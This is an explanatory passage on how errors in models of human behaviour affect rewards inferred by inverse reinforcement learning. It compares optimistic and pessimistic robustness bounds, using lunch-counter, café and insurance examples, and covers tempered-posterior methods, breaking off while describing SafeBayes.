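Halving the mistake halves either bound if the discount rates in the denominators stay close to each other. The bounds can still be very large. With $R_{\max}=1$ and beliefs that are off by one percentage point, the fraction in the first bound is 0.9 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma=0.99$. So for people who plan far ahead, a better model lowers these bounds without guaranteeing that the inferred reward is accurate.

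### Objections to the guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2024) raise three objections in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. First, Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any choice, so the likelihood is flat in that direction, $c$ is 0, and the bound is infinite. In the lunch counter example, fixing lunch B's value at 0 solves this problem. In sequences of decisions, the flat directions are harder to list, and some of them matter once the environment changes.

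Squared distance is also a poor measure of how badly a machine will behave. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves the parameters a long way but leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Reward differences of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same point, but if the first is correct, a machine that optimises the second will bring the wrong lunch every time. This hardly matters if the person is nearly indifferent, but if the scale is arbitrary, a tiny distance can correspond to a complete reversal of what the person wants. Skalse and Abate use a different measure of distance and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion.

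Their third objection is that strong log-concavity is opaque and that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues give an example in which it fails, involving navigation on a three-by-three grid. To see why it can fail, suppose someone at a street corner turns right, towards a street with both a café and a bookshop, and will visit whichever they like more. Turning left is worth 0. If the café is worth 2 and the bookshop 0, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ turns right 88% of the time, and the same is true if the values are swapped. If each is worth 1, they turn right only 73% of the time. The two extreme explanations therefore fit a right turn better than the compromise, so the likelihood dips between them. A small change in the person's behaviour further down the street could switch the learner's estimate from one extreme to the other.

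Hong and colleagues do not claim to know whether the condition holds in typical problems, and Skalse and Abate list these issues as limitations to remove in future work.

The theorem counts a model as better if it has a lower divergence at the true reward, and adding a true fact about the person does not always lower it. Suppose the menu pulls the buyer towards B by 1.2, while an old habit pulls them towards A by the same amount. The two cancel, so a learner that knows about neither infers the correct difference of 1. If it learns about the habit alone, it subtracts 1.2 and concludes that the person prefers B. Its model of the person is now more realistic, but the divergence has risen from 0 to 0.11. As before, the learner could predict lunch orders accurately, so checking its predictions would not reveal the error.

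### A newer bound, measured in lost reward

An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids two of these problems. In the paper's method, the learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, to learn a reward function that works in all of them. The appendix's analysis leaves out directions in which demonstrations are uninformative. It also measures error by how much reward the learner loses when it acts on what it has inferred, instead of by distance between parameters.

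The main theory assumes that the expert follows the entropy-based model exactly. The appendix relaxes this and lets the expert behave as if they had a slightly different reward function. Up to constant factors, the machine's loss is then at most

$$(\text{estimation error})+\varepsilon_{\text{mis}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is the expert's own loss in the worst of the available environments. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second. A machine that learns from a mildly mistaken expert can therefore end up about as good as that expert, and the bound promises nothing better. If the only mistake is that the learner has misjudged how random the expert is, $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ grows with the square of the misjudgement, so halving it cuts this part of the bound to a quarter.

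"Mildly" is a strict condition here, because the distance between the expert's apparent and real reward parameters must be at most $1/R$, where $R$ grows with the square of the task's length. In the paper's experiments, which use 100-step tasks, $R$ is 202,000. For a reward vector of length 1, the condition fails if the expert's randomness differs from the assumed level by more than about 0.0005%. The proof does not cover larger errors, but they need not be disastrous, because the condition is sufficient, not necessary.

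The same substitute reward must also explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. This excludes the lunch buyer who is only sometimes in a hurry, because their rushed and unhurried choices imply different rewards.

### Experiments that move the model towards the person

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward errors shrink in practice. They used three gridworlds, small maps of squares that an agent crosses with 30% noise in its actions, and three settings of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a pilot lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. The simulated people had the kinds of biases the theory covers, and the learner's model was wrong about these biases to varying degrees. As the model came closer to the simulated person, the inferred reward generally came closer to the true one, without the catastrophic errors of the adversarial construction.

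This evidence is useful because log-concavity can fail in navigation tasks, so the encouraging pattern may hold in cases the proof doesn't cover. But the experimenters simulated only a few simple biases, and they knew the form of each.

Real people are harder to test because researchers can't set their biases. Hong and colleagues recorded 10 human demonstrators and trained a policy to imitate them. They then blended this policy with the standard model. Again, the reward error shrank as the imitating policy's share of the blend grew.

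This result is less surprising than it may seem, because the models are blended with the person's real policy. KL divergence is convex, so a model that is nine-tenths the real policy has at most a tenth of the original divergence. Blending in more of the real policy is therefore guaranteed to improve the model until it is perfect. A researcher who adds impatience to a human model, and then limited attention, has no such guarantee, because they do not have the person's real policy to blend in. The experiment is a good test of whether moderate, realistic model errors are catastrophic, but it does not show which changes to a model would improve it.

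### When irrational people are easier to understand

Modelling people's biases can have benefits beyond avoiding errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a learner with a correct model of a person's biases can sometimes infer more about the reward from that person's behaviour than from a perfectly rational person's.

Each simulated bias comes from a different change to the Bellman update, the step in which a planner computes a state's value from the reward available now and the value of the states that may follow. Lowering the discount factor makes the simulated person short-sighted. Distorting the probabilities of the next states makes them optimistic or gives them an illusion of control. Passing the rewards through a curve that exaggerates losses makes them loss-averse.

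In one experiment, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments with 10 states each, and 64 possible reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 actions and updated its beliefs exactly, using the correct model of the bias. For every type of bias except loss aversion, at least one degree of the bias made the reward easier to infer than it was from a rational person's actions.

A driving simulation shows why. A car has to merge into traffic, and the driver's reward function is one of four. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the learner typically gives the true reward a probability of 25%, as it would by guessing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if they badly want to go fast, but merges normally under the other reward functions. This lets the learner tell some of the reward functions apart,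 and its typical probability for the true one rises to 50%.

Noise can be informative in the same way. If someone always picks the better of two lunches, we learn which one they prefer but not how strongly. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes picks the worse one, and we can infer the strength of their preference from how often they do. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments perfectly rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while the Boltzmann-rational policy identifies it completely.

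These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume Boltzmann choice with $\beta=10$ instead, the harm was much greater than any difference between biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes they considered both will infer that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

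In many of the simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that used the Boltzmann assumption. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount rate and a fixed planning horizon, also gave better results than ignoring short-sightedness. This supports the optimistic view more directly than the blending experiment does, because the improved models were wrong in ways that real models might be.

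But someone still has to find out which type of bias people have. Chan and colleagues gave their learner this information and tested it on simulated people. They report that Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn biases from behaviour in 2019, found only a very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann choice and attributed this to the brittleness of their neural network planner. A more basic obstacle is that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both biases and rewards from the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018.

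### Recent attempts to build richer models

One way around this obstacle is to assume something about how a person's errors change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer that assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice approaches zero over time can learn their favourite genre but not how much they like the others. Someone who always watches thrillers might like nothing else or might like all genres equally.

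A stronger result follows from the stronger assumption that the viewer chooses in a Boltzmann-rational way according to their current estimate of each genre's reward, and that this estimate approaches the truth. The observer can then treat the whole history as if it came from a viewer with fixed tastes, and infer the rewards from the overall choice frequencies. If the sum of the viewer's errors after $t$ choices grows no faster than $\sqrt t$, the amount these errors contribute to the observer's error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt t$. More data helps here even though the fixed-taste model is wrong, because the viewer's mistakes become rarer and later choices outweigh them. It doesn't help in the same way with the lunch buyer, whose hurry never wears off. The observer also needs to know $\beta$, and the bound is weak for genres that the viewer rarely chooses.

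Another approach allows $\beta$ to vary from one judgement to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply this to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. A second language model estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced a person's preferred answer, and the learner sets

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(\tau-D))},$$

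where $\tau$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. Suspect judgements therefore count for less. Horter and colleagues simulated annotators who preferred a biased answer to the correct one three times out of four. With a constant $\beta$, a Bradley–Terry fit to such votes favours the biased answer. It switches to the correct one once $\beta$ for the sound votes is more than three times as high as for the biased ones. With $k=5$ and $\tau=0.5$, for instance, estimates of 0.1 and 0.9 would give $\beta$ values of 0.88 and 0.12, which is more than enough. In their tests, the adjusted training made the resulting model choose the unbiased answer more often, without lowering its performance on unrelated tasks.

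The method changes the outcome because the detector can distinguish biased answers from sound ones. The test questions have correct answers, and Horter and colleagues used some of these to choose $k$ and $\tau$. They also calibrated one detector on 20 labelled examples of each bias. Matters of taste have no answer key, so it would be much harder to know whether the detector had removed a bias or overruled a genuine preference.

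Fitting a richer model can also suggest biases that people do not have. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) examines a standard model of how people learn from uncertain feedback, which uses separate, constant learning rates for good and bad news. When the model is fitted to human choices, the results suggest that people give more weight to good news and to whatever confirms their earlier choices. The same two biases appear when the model is fitted to a simulated agent that updates by Bayes' rule and has neither. The agent's learning rate falls as it gathers evidence, and a model with constant rates can represent this only as a bias. A reward learner that adjusted for these apparent biases would correct errors the agent never made.

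When a model is hard to fit to people, it may be possible to change how people judge behaviour so that they match the model better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and interfaces that lead annotators to judge clips of behaviour by the quantity the learner assumes they use. This could be the total reward collected in the clip, or regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Annotators would still have their own views about which outcomes are good, but would express them in a form the learner can interpret.

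## The view that small modelling errors can ruin the inferred reward

Models of people will always contain some error. In three papers from 2023 and 2024, Skalse and Abate ask whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward, and they work out which errors the standard human models are robust to. Some large errors are harmless, but for some tiny ones they prove that no useful guarantee about the inferred reward is possible.

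### What counts as getting the reward right

With unlimited data, a learner that assumes the human model $f$ infers a reward function $R_H$ that satisfies the equation introduced earlier, $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$, where $g(R^*)$ is the person's real policy. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$ if, for every $R^*$, every $R_H$ that solves this equation is close enough to $R^*$. They also require that $f$ would give an acceptable answer if it were the correct model, and that it can reproduce any policy that $g$ produces.

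Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. This is why a reward difference of −0.20 could fit the lunch orders exactly.

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate use two standards for "close enough". The weaker standard requires $R_H$ and $R^*$ to have the same optimal policies, so a machine that finds the best policy for $R_H$ has also found the best one for the person. The stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine can't find the best policy and has to choose among worse ones, as real systems often do.

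Suppose the lunch counter also sells lunch C, and the person values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. They buy A 80% of the time and otherwise pick B or C at random, so they buy each of those 10% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta=1$ infers that A is better than the other two by about 2.08 and that B and C are equally good. It finds the optimal policy, always buying A, but gets the ordering wrong, since the person would rather eat B every day than C. If A sold out, the inferred reward would give a machine no reason to bring B rather than C.

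### Which errors the standard models tolerate

The Boltzmann learner infers the value of an action from how often the person takes it, so the most frequent action in each state gets the highest inferred value. Skalse and Abate prove that, as long as the person takes every action with positive probability, the inferred optimal policies are right if and only if the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one. This condition extends the 50% threshold from the original lunch example to any number of options and to sequences of decisions.

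The condition allows behaviour very different from what the Boltzmann formula predicts. A person can make mistakes at a constant rate regardless of the stakes, or respond far too strongly to small differences, and the learner will still find the right optimal policies. In a sequence of decisions, however, the best action is the one with the best long-run consequences, so someone who usually takes a small reward nearby instead of a larger one further away violates the condition.

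To get the whole ordering right, the learner can be wrong only about the rationality parameter $\beta$. As before, an error in $\beta$ changes only the scale of the rewards. The person's $\beta$ may depend on their reward function, so people who care more about the outcomes can be more careful, but it must be the same in every state. Similarly, the maximum causal entropy model gets the ordering right only if its sole error is in the weight $\alpha$. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors under which this model still gets the optimal policies right.

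The optimality model is not robust to any error, even under the weaker standard. A learner that uses it concludes that whatever the person does is optimal, so any mistake the person makes becomes part of the inferred optimal policy.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. In 2023, Skalse and Abate thought this might be less serious than it sounded, because both of their standards are all-or-nothing. They wrote that if the learner's discount rate was nearly right, its inferred optimal policies would presumably be similar to the true ones. To check this, they needed a way to measure how wrong a reward function is.

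### A distance between reward functions

Such a measure should ignore differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. One of these is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and change the reward function to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The person now receives an extra $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for entering state $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ for leaving it one step later. Discounting reduces the later amount by a factor of $\gamma$, so the two cancel. Over a whole course of action, the total discounted reward changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This change is the same for every policy.

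Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action is also harmless, provided the action's average reward stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *STARC*, proposed a distance that ignores all three. Among the reward functions that differ from $R$ only by shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, let $C(R)$ be the one with the smallest Euclidean length. The version of the STARC distance that Skalse and Abate use scales these to length 1 and takes half the distance between them:

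$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\|\frac{C(R_1)}{\|C(R_1)\|}-\frac{C(R_2)}{\|C(R_2)\|}\right\|.$$

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For the three lunches, $C$ subtracts the average reward, so the true values of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, and the inferred values become 1.39, −0.69 and −0.69. The angle between these two lists, treated as vectors, is 30 degrees, which gives a distance of 0.26.

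The distance also limits how much harm a machine can do. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under $R_1$, the person's reward function. If a machine switches from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high, then the person's loss satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\ \le\ U\,\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant. There is also a lower bound of the same form on the worst such loss. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the worst-case loss to be a small share of what is at stake.

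With this distance, Skalse and Abate can describe every error that the Boltzmann and entropy models tolerate up to a distance of $\varepsilon$. An error is tolerated if, whatever the person's reward function, they behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward function within $\varepsilon$ of it. The newer bound on lost reward from the previous section similarly assumes that the expert acts as if they had a slightly different reward function. Skalse and Abate's conference paper lets the standardised reward move by about $\varepsilon$ times its length. Their longer paper corrects this to about $2\varepsilon$, so the models tolerate errors twice as large as first calculated.

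### Small changes in behaviour

The condition can be hard to check for a particular bias, so Skalse and Abate also study a simpler question. If we know only that the person's policy is always within some small distance $\delta$ of the model's prediction, is the inferred reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one?

They prove that a model is robust to small deviations in behaviour if and only if it satisfies a separation condition, which requires that reward functions more than $\varepsilon$ apart always produce policies more than $\delta$ apart. If two very different reward functions produce nearly the same behaviour, a slight deviation is enough to make a person with one look like a person with the other.

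No continuous human model meets this condition for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, however small $\delta$ is. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward function cause only small changes in behaviour, which is true of both the Boltzmann and entropy models. At the two-lunch counter, someone who values A over B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone who values B over A by 0.01 picks it 49.75% of the time. Their reward functions are as far apart as possible, with a STARC distance of 1, but their choice probabilities differ by only half a percentage point.

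In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof uses only reward functions very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. Requiring reward functions to be above a certain size isn't enough to exclude weak preferences, because potential shaping can increase a reward function's size without affecting behaviour. If the person values one lunch at 100 and the other at 100.01, the rewards are large but the preference is as weak as before.

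The remedy works better if the minimum applies to the strength of the preference. If the values of the two lunches always differ by at least 1, the person picks A either at least 73% of the time or at most 27% of the time, so a small change in behaviour can't make a preference for one lunch look like a preference for the other. With more options, preferences must not be too strong either. Someone who values A at 40, B at 20 and C at 0 will almost always choose A, and so will someone who values B at 0 and C at 20, so the learner gets almost no evidence about whether the person prefers B or C.

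This theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every reward function, but not one limited to preferences of moderate strength. The results on discount rates and dynamics are harder to avoid.

### A discount rate of 0.90 or 0.91

Skalse and Abate show that their earlier guess about discount rates was too optimistic. If a human model is unaffected by potential shaping, as all three standard models are, even the slightest error in the discount rate makes it impossible to guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. The only exception is an environment in which actions never affect what happens next. They describe reward functions at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated. Their formula gives 0.71 for a right angle and 0.5 for an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

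An appendix to the paper explains the result with an environment of three states. To put numbers on it, suppose that someone leaving work can go straight home or stop at a café first. The learner assumes a discount rate of 0.90 and is considering two reward functions:

| | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight home | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Going from work to the café | 0 | 90 |
| Going from the café to home | 1 | −99 |
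| Value of the café route at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Value of the café route at 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.09 |

$R_2$ is $R_1$ with potential shaping, where $\Phi$ is 100 at the café and 0 elsewhere. At a discount rate of 0.90, this adds 90 to the first part of the café route and subtracts 100 from the second, which is discounted to 90, so the changes cancel. Under both reward functions, the café route is worth 0.40 more than going straight home. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ would take it 60% of the time in either case, so the learner cannot tell the two reward functions apart.

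At 0.91, the changes no longer cancel. The café route is still better under $R_1$, but going straight home is better under $R_2$. A larger $\Phi$ would have the same effect even if the discount rates were closer together. In general, shaping by $x$ at the café changes the value of the café route by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)x$, where $\gamma_1$ is the assumed discount rate and $\gamma_2$ is the other one. An error of 0.001 would therefore reverse the preference if $x$ were a little over 400.

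$R_2$ is absurd for a trip to a café, but these numbers would be ordinary for a loan. Someone who borrows 90 now and repays 99 a year later comes out slightly ahead at a yearly discount rate of 0.90 and slightly behind at 0.91. Financial decisions often involve large gains and costs that nearly cancel, and they depend heavily on the discount rate. Skalse and Abate also note that estimates of how people discount the future cover a fairly wide range, so a learner is unlikely to get within 0.01 of the right rate.

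However, the theorem compares the inferred and true reward functions at the same discount rate, and a machine may plan with the inferred reward at a different rate from the person's. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person discounts at 0.91, while the learner assumes 0.90. If the machine also plans at 0.90 in the same environment, its best policy is to do whatever the person does most often, which is also the best policy for that person, so the errors in inference and planning cancel. They may stop cancelling if an engineer corrects the discount rate without inferring the reward again, or if the machine moves to a new environment.

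Skalse and Abate cover this kind of transfer in the longer paper. They prove that even if the human model is exactly right, two reward functions that the learner cannot tell apart at one discount rate can rank policies in opposite orders at another. The same can happen when the effects of actions change. This is the identifiability problem from the example of the driver and the closed bridge. A wrong discount rate causes errors in much the same way, because differences between reward functions that would be harmless at the assumed rate matter at the real one.

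### Wrong beliefs about what actions lead to

The result for transition dynamics has the same form. If the learner is wrong about the probabilities of what happens after even a single action, nothing can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. This applies to all three standard human models, and to any other that depends only on an action's average reward and not on how the reward is divided among its outcomes.

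Insurance is a simple case. Suppose a cyclist can insure a bicycle for a premium of 10 and gets back 90 more than the premium if a thief takes it. If the chance of theft is 10%, these rewards average out to zero:

$$0.9\times(-10)+0.1\times 90=0.$$

At the real chance of 9%, insurance loses an average of 1 under this reward function. A learner that assumes a 10% chance cannot distinguish this function from one under which insurance never brings a gain or loss. Multiplying both amounts in the first function by 1,000 raises the average loss to 1,000 without changing anything the learner can observe.

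Skalse and Abate's example is a slippery grid, on which an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to end up to the right, above right or below right. One reward function could give 1 for each of these outcomes, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so an agent on the slippery grid would behave the same under either. On a grid without slipping, the first function rewards moving right and the second penalises it. If the rewards for moving left are the negatives of these, a machine that learned the second function when the first was correct would go left when it should go right.

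Observing the cyclist for longer would not correct the learner's belief about the chance of theft, but a police record of bicycle thefts could.

### How much the worst cases matter

These results all describe the worst case. A single pair of reward functions is enough to show that a human model isn't robust, even if the model gives good answers for nearly every other pair. So we can't use these theorems to determine how often a learner with a slightly wrong discount rate would be badly wrong.

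Skalse and Abate suggest a way around this limitation. Suppose the true reward function has a 95% probability of belonging to a set of likely reward functions, and the learner always chooses from that set when it can. If the human model is robust within the set, the inferred reward will be close to the true one with at least 95% probability. The set might, for example, contain only simple reward functions, or only those that reward a few events.

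In some cases, such a restriction removes all the counterexamples. If only one kind of step carries a reward, the discount rate does not affect which policies are optimal. Potential shaping also cannot turn one such reward function into another, because it would add rewards elsewhere. A learner can then recover the right optimal policies despite assuming the wrong discount rate.

But the set has to contain the true reward function. In the café example, a learner that starts out favouring modest rewards will favour $R_1$ over $R_2$, and no amount of behaviour interpreted at 0.90 will change that. This is sensible for cafés, but the learner would favour $R_1$ just as strongly for a borrower, for whom $R_2$ is closer to the truth. The restriction helps only if someone already knows roughly what the person values.

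The STARC distance is also a demanding measure, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. It takes into account the ranking of all policies, including terrible ones that no machine would consider. It also measures losses as a share of what is at stake, so if someone prefers lunch A to lunch B by only 0.01, bringing them B every day counts as a total failure. Skalse and Abate think a weaker measure might allow weaker guarantees.

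### Why the optimistic bound can also be true

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and colleagues prove that the squared error in the reward is at most $2/c$ times the weighted policy divergence. Skalse and Abate's theorems rest on different assumptions, so their results only appear to contradict this one.

One difference is that the curvature $c$ must be positive. In the café example, the person's behaviour at a discount rate of 0.90 depends on the reward for the first part of the route plus 0.9 times the reward for the second. The likelihood stays the same if we raise one reward and lower the other to compensate, so $c$ is 0 and the bound is infinite. We can make $c$ positive by fixing the reward for the first part at 0, but this excludes $R_2$ and every other reward that resembles a loan.

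Rewards must also have a maximum size. Hong and colleagues' bound for short-sighted people includes $R_{\max}$, and the café example shows why. If $\Phi$ can be at most 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate changes the value of the café route by at most 0.1, too little to reverse a preference of 0.4. Skalse and Abate set no such limit, so they can make $\Phi$ as large as they need.

Finally, the two sides measure error differently, but it is possible to convert one measure into the other if the person's preferences are strong enough. Suppose that the parameters $\theta$ describe the standardised reward $C(R)$ directly, with no flat directions left, and that the true reward has length at least $m$. An error of length $e<m$ can then rotate the reward by an angle of at most $\arcsin(e/m)$, which keeps the STARC distance at or below $e/(\sqrt2\,m)$. Substituting Hong and colleagues' bound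 for $e$ gives

$$d(R_H,R^*)\ \le\ \frac1m\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{avg}}}{c}},\qquad\text{provided that}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_{\text{avg}}}{c}}<m.$$

So under these assumptions, an almost-right human model gives an almost-right ranking of policies, even by Skalse and Abate's measure. Because of the square root, the bound on the STARC distance shrinks more slowly than the original bound suggests, and halving it requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. As $m$ approaches 0, the guarantee disappears, which is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem about near ties.

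In the original two-lunch example, the true difference between A and B was 1. For the learner that ignored the menu, the bound allows an error of up to 1.33, which is enough to reverse the preference. For the learner that accounted for half of the menu's pull, the bound is 0.61, so that learner was certain to rank the two lunches correctly.

Researchers still disagree about how often the assumptions hold. Hong and colleagues report that many natural biases satisfied strong log-concavity in their experiments. In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite Chan and colleagues' simulations as evidence that errors can shrink when the human model improves. But such simulations usually give the learner the right discount rate and dynamics, unless the experimenter deliberately changes them, and keep the rewards within a modest range. The optimistic bound is most convincing for a machine that will work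 in the setting where it learned, on tasks with moderate stakes. It is much less reassuring for a machine that will use the inferred reward elsewhere, or for decisions in which large gains and losses nearly cancel.

### Whether more realistic models would escape

Nobody believes the three standard models are accurate, but in the longer paper Skalse and Abate argue that most of their results will also apply to better ones.

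They first argue that any useful continuous human model must respond to the scale of a person's rewards. Suppose a model predicted the same behaviour whenever we multiplied all the rewards by the same positive number. We could then shrink the rewards towards zero without changing the prediction. By continuity, the model would predict the same behaviour at zero, where the person doesn't care about anything, so it would predict that behaviour for everyone. Skalse and Abate expect many new models to include something like $\beta$ for this reason, and to tolerate errors in it.

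A similar argument suggests that the weaknesses will carry over too. Moving reward between an action's outcomes does not change the expected value of any policy, so it does not change the predictions of a model in which people respond only to expected value. Such a model is therefore sensitive to errors in the assumed dynamics. If people in the model also discount the future at a constant rate, potential shaping will usually leave its predictions unchanged, and the model will usually be sensitive to errors in that rate. This applies whether a researcher writes the model by hand or trains it on data.

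Real people may not fit this description. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a constant rate does. A hyperbolic discounter is more impatient about short delays than long ones. The two terms in potential shaping cancel because the rate is constant, so the proof does not carry over directly, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds. People are also often sensitive to risk, so they may care about how an action's reward varies across its possible outcomes as well as its average. Models that include risk sensitivity could in principle distinguish reward functions that standard models cannot, but they would add parameters that the learner could get wrong.

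Skalse and Abate conclude that it may be very difficult, perhaps prohibitively so, to guarantee that IRL will infer people's preferences reliably in the real world. They suggest safeguards rather than abandoning IRL: examining inferred reward functions carefully before using them, combining behaviour with other data, and building machines that allow for errors in their reward function. They also want more algorithms designed to withstand errors in the model, such as one that Viano and colleagues proposed in 2021 for learners that are wrong about the effects of actions.

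## The view that a doubtful model should be updated more slowly

If every human model contains some error, a learner could keep the model it has and give each observation less weight. Statisticians do this with a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(R\mid D)\ \propto\ P(D\mid R)^{\eta}\,P(R).$$

At $\eta=1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at $\eta=0$ the learner ignores the data and keeps its prior. A value in between multiplies the data's contribution to the log odds by $\eta$. At $\eta=0.1$, ten choices count as much as one does in ordinary updating.

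Bayes' theorem has no $\eta$ in it, so the change needs a justification. The usual one builds on the derivation by Bissiri and colleagues, in which the posterior balances fit to the data against closeness to the prior. Jewson writes this balance as a minimisation problem. With $\eta$ included, the learner picks the distribution $Q$ over reward functions that minimises

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim Q}\big[-\log P(D\mid R)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,P(R)\big).$$

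The left-hand term is large if $Q$ favours reward functions that predict the data badly, and the right-hand term is large if $Q$ is far from the prior. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. When the model is correct, $\eta=1$ is the natural choice. When it is wrong, the goal is only to find the reward function with the smallest expected loss, and multiplying the loss by 10 does not change the answer. As Wu and Martin explain, this leaves the scale of the loss open, so someone has to choose it.

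*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues more bluntly that every model is misspecified, so a person who updates as if theirs were correct misstates their own beliefs, and tempering is more honest. This is a reason to use some $\eta$ below 1, but it doesn't establish which value to use or whether the conclusions will be right.

### The lunch buyer at a lower learning rate

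A fixed $\eta$ delays certainty in the wrong reward function but doesn't prevent it. The hurried lunch buyer prefers A but picks it only 45% of the time. If an ordinary learner considers only two reward functions, each choice adds an average of 0.10 to the log odds in favour of the wrong one. At $\eta=0.1$, each choice adds an average of 0.01, so the expected log odds are 1 after 100 choices and 10 after 1,000. The ordinary learner reaches 10 after 100 choices.

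If the prior odds are equal, tempering also leaves the learner's best guess unchanged, because the same reward function leads at every positive $\eta$. Only the learner's confidence changes, which matters if the machine can do something other than act on its guess. Suppose it can ask the person which lunch they would really prefer, and asking reduces the reward by 0.05 on the scale where the lunches differ by 1. Asking is worthwhile until the machine is 95% sure. The expected log odds reach that level after about 29 choices at $\eta=1$ and about 294 at $\eta=0.1$, so the slower learner has far more opportunities to ask and discover its mistake.

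To rule out certainty altogether, $\eta$ has to fall as data accumulate. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, arrive at such a rule by treating the observed data as a slightly corrupted version of data the model could have produced. Their learner does not condition on the exact observations. It conditions on the model's data falling within some distance of them, and the result is called a coarsened posterior. If the learner measures distance by KL divergence and gives the tolerated distance an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$, the coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered one with

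$$\eta=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}.$$

With few observations, $\eta$ is close to 1, but it approaches $\alpha/n$ as observations accumulate, so the whole data set never counts for more than $\alpha$ observations. The table shows the expected log odds in favour of the wrong reward.

| Choices observed | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=0.1$ | Coarsened, $\alpha=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 4.8 |
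| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 5.0 |

With $\alpha=50$ the expected log odds never pass 5, which means odds of about 148 to 1, but that is still a lot of confidence in a false conclusion. The limit is this high because $\alpha=50$ allows for an average divergence of only 0.02, while the learner's model is off by 0.175 at the true reward. If the learner allowed for an average of 0.175, $\alpha$ would be about 5.7 and the expected log odds would level off at 0.57, leaving the learner 64% sure of the false conclusion. This seems about the right amount of doubt, but the learner can't choose that $\alpha$ without knowing how wrong its model is.

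$\alpha$ effectively sets how lopsided the choices must be before the learner becomes confident. With $\alpha=20$, a machine that asks until it is 95% sure will typically keep asking about someone who picks B 55% of the time, but stop asking about someone who picks it 60% of the time. If the menu's pull were a little stronger and raised B's share to 60%, the machine would again become confident in the wrong reward. Coarsening works best when samples are very large and modelling errors are small. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) uses it to sort cells into types, where huge samples make the results very sensitive to small errors in the assumed shape of each cluster.

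### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

Peter Grünwald's method, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe the procedure and test it. It works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments use 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
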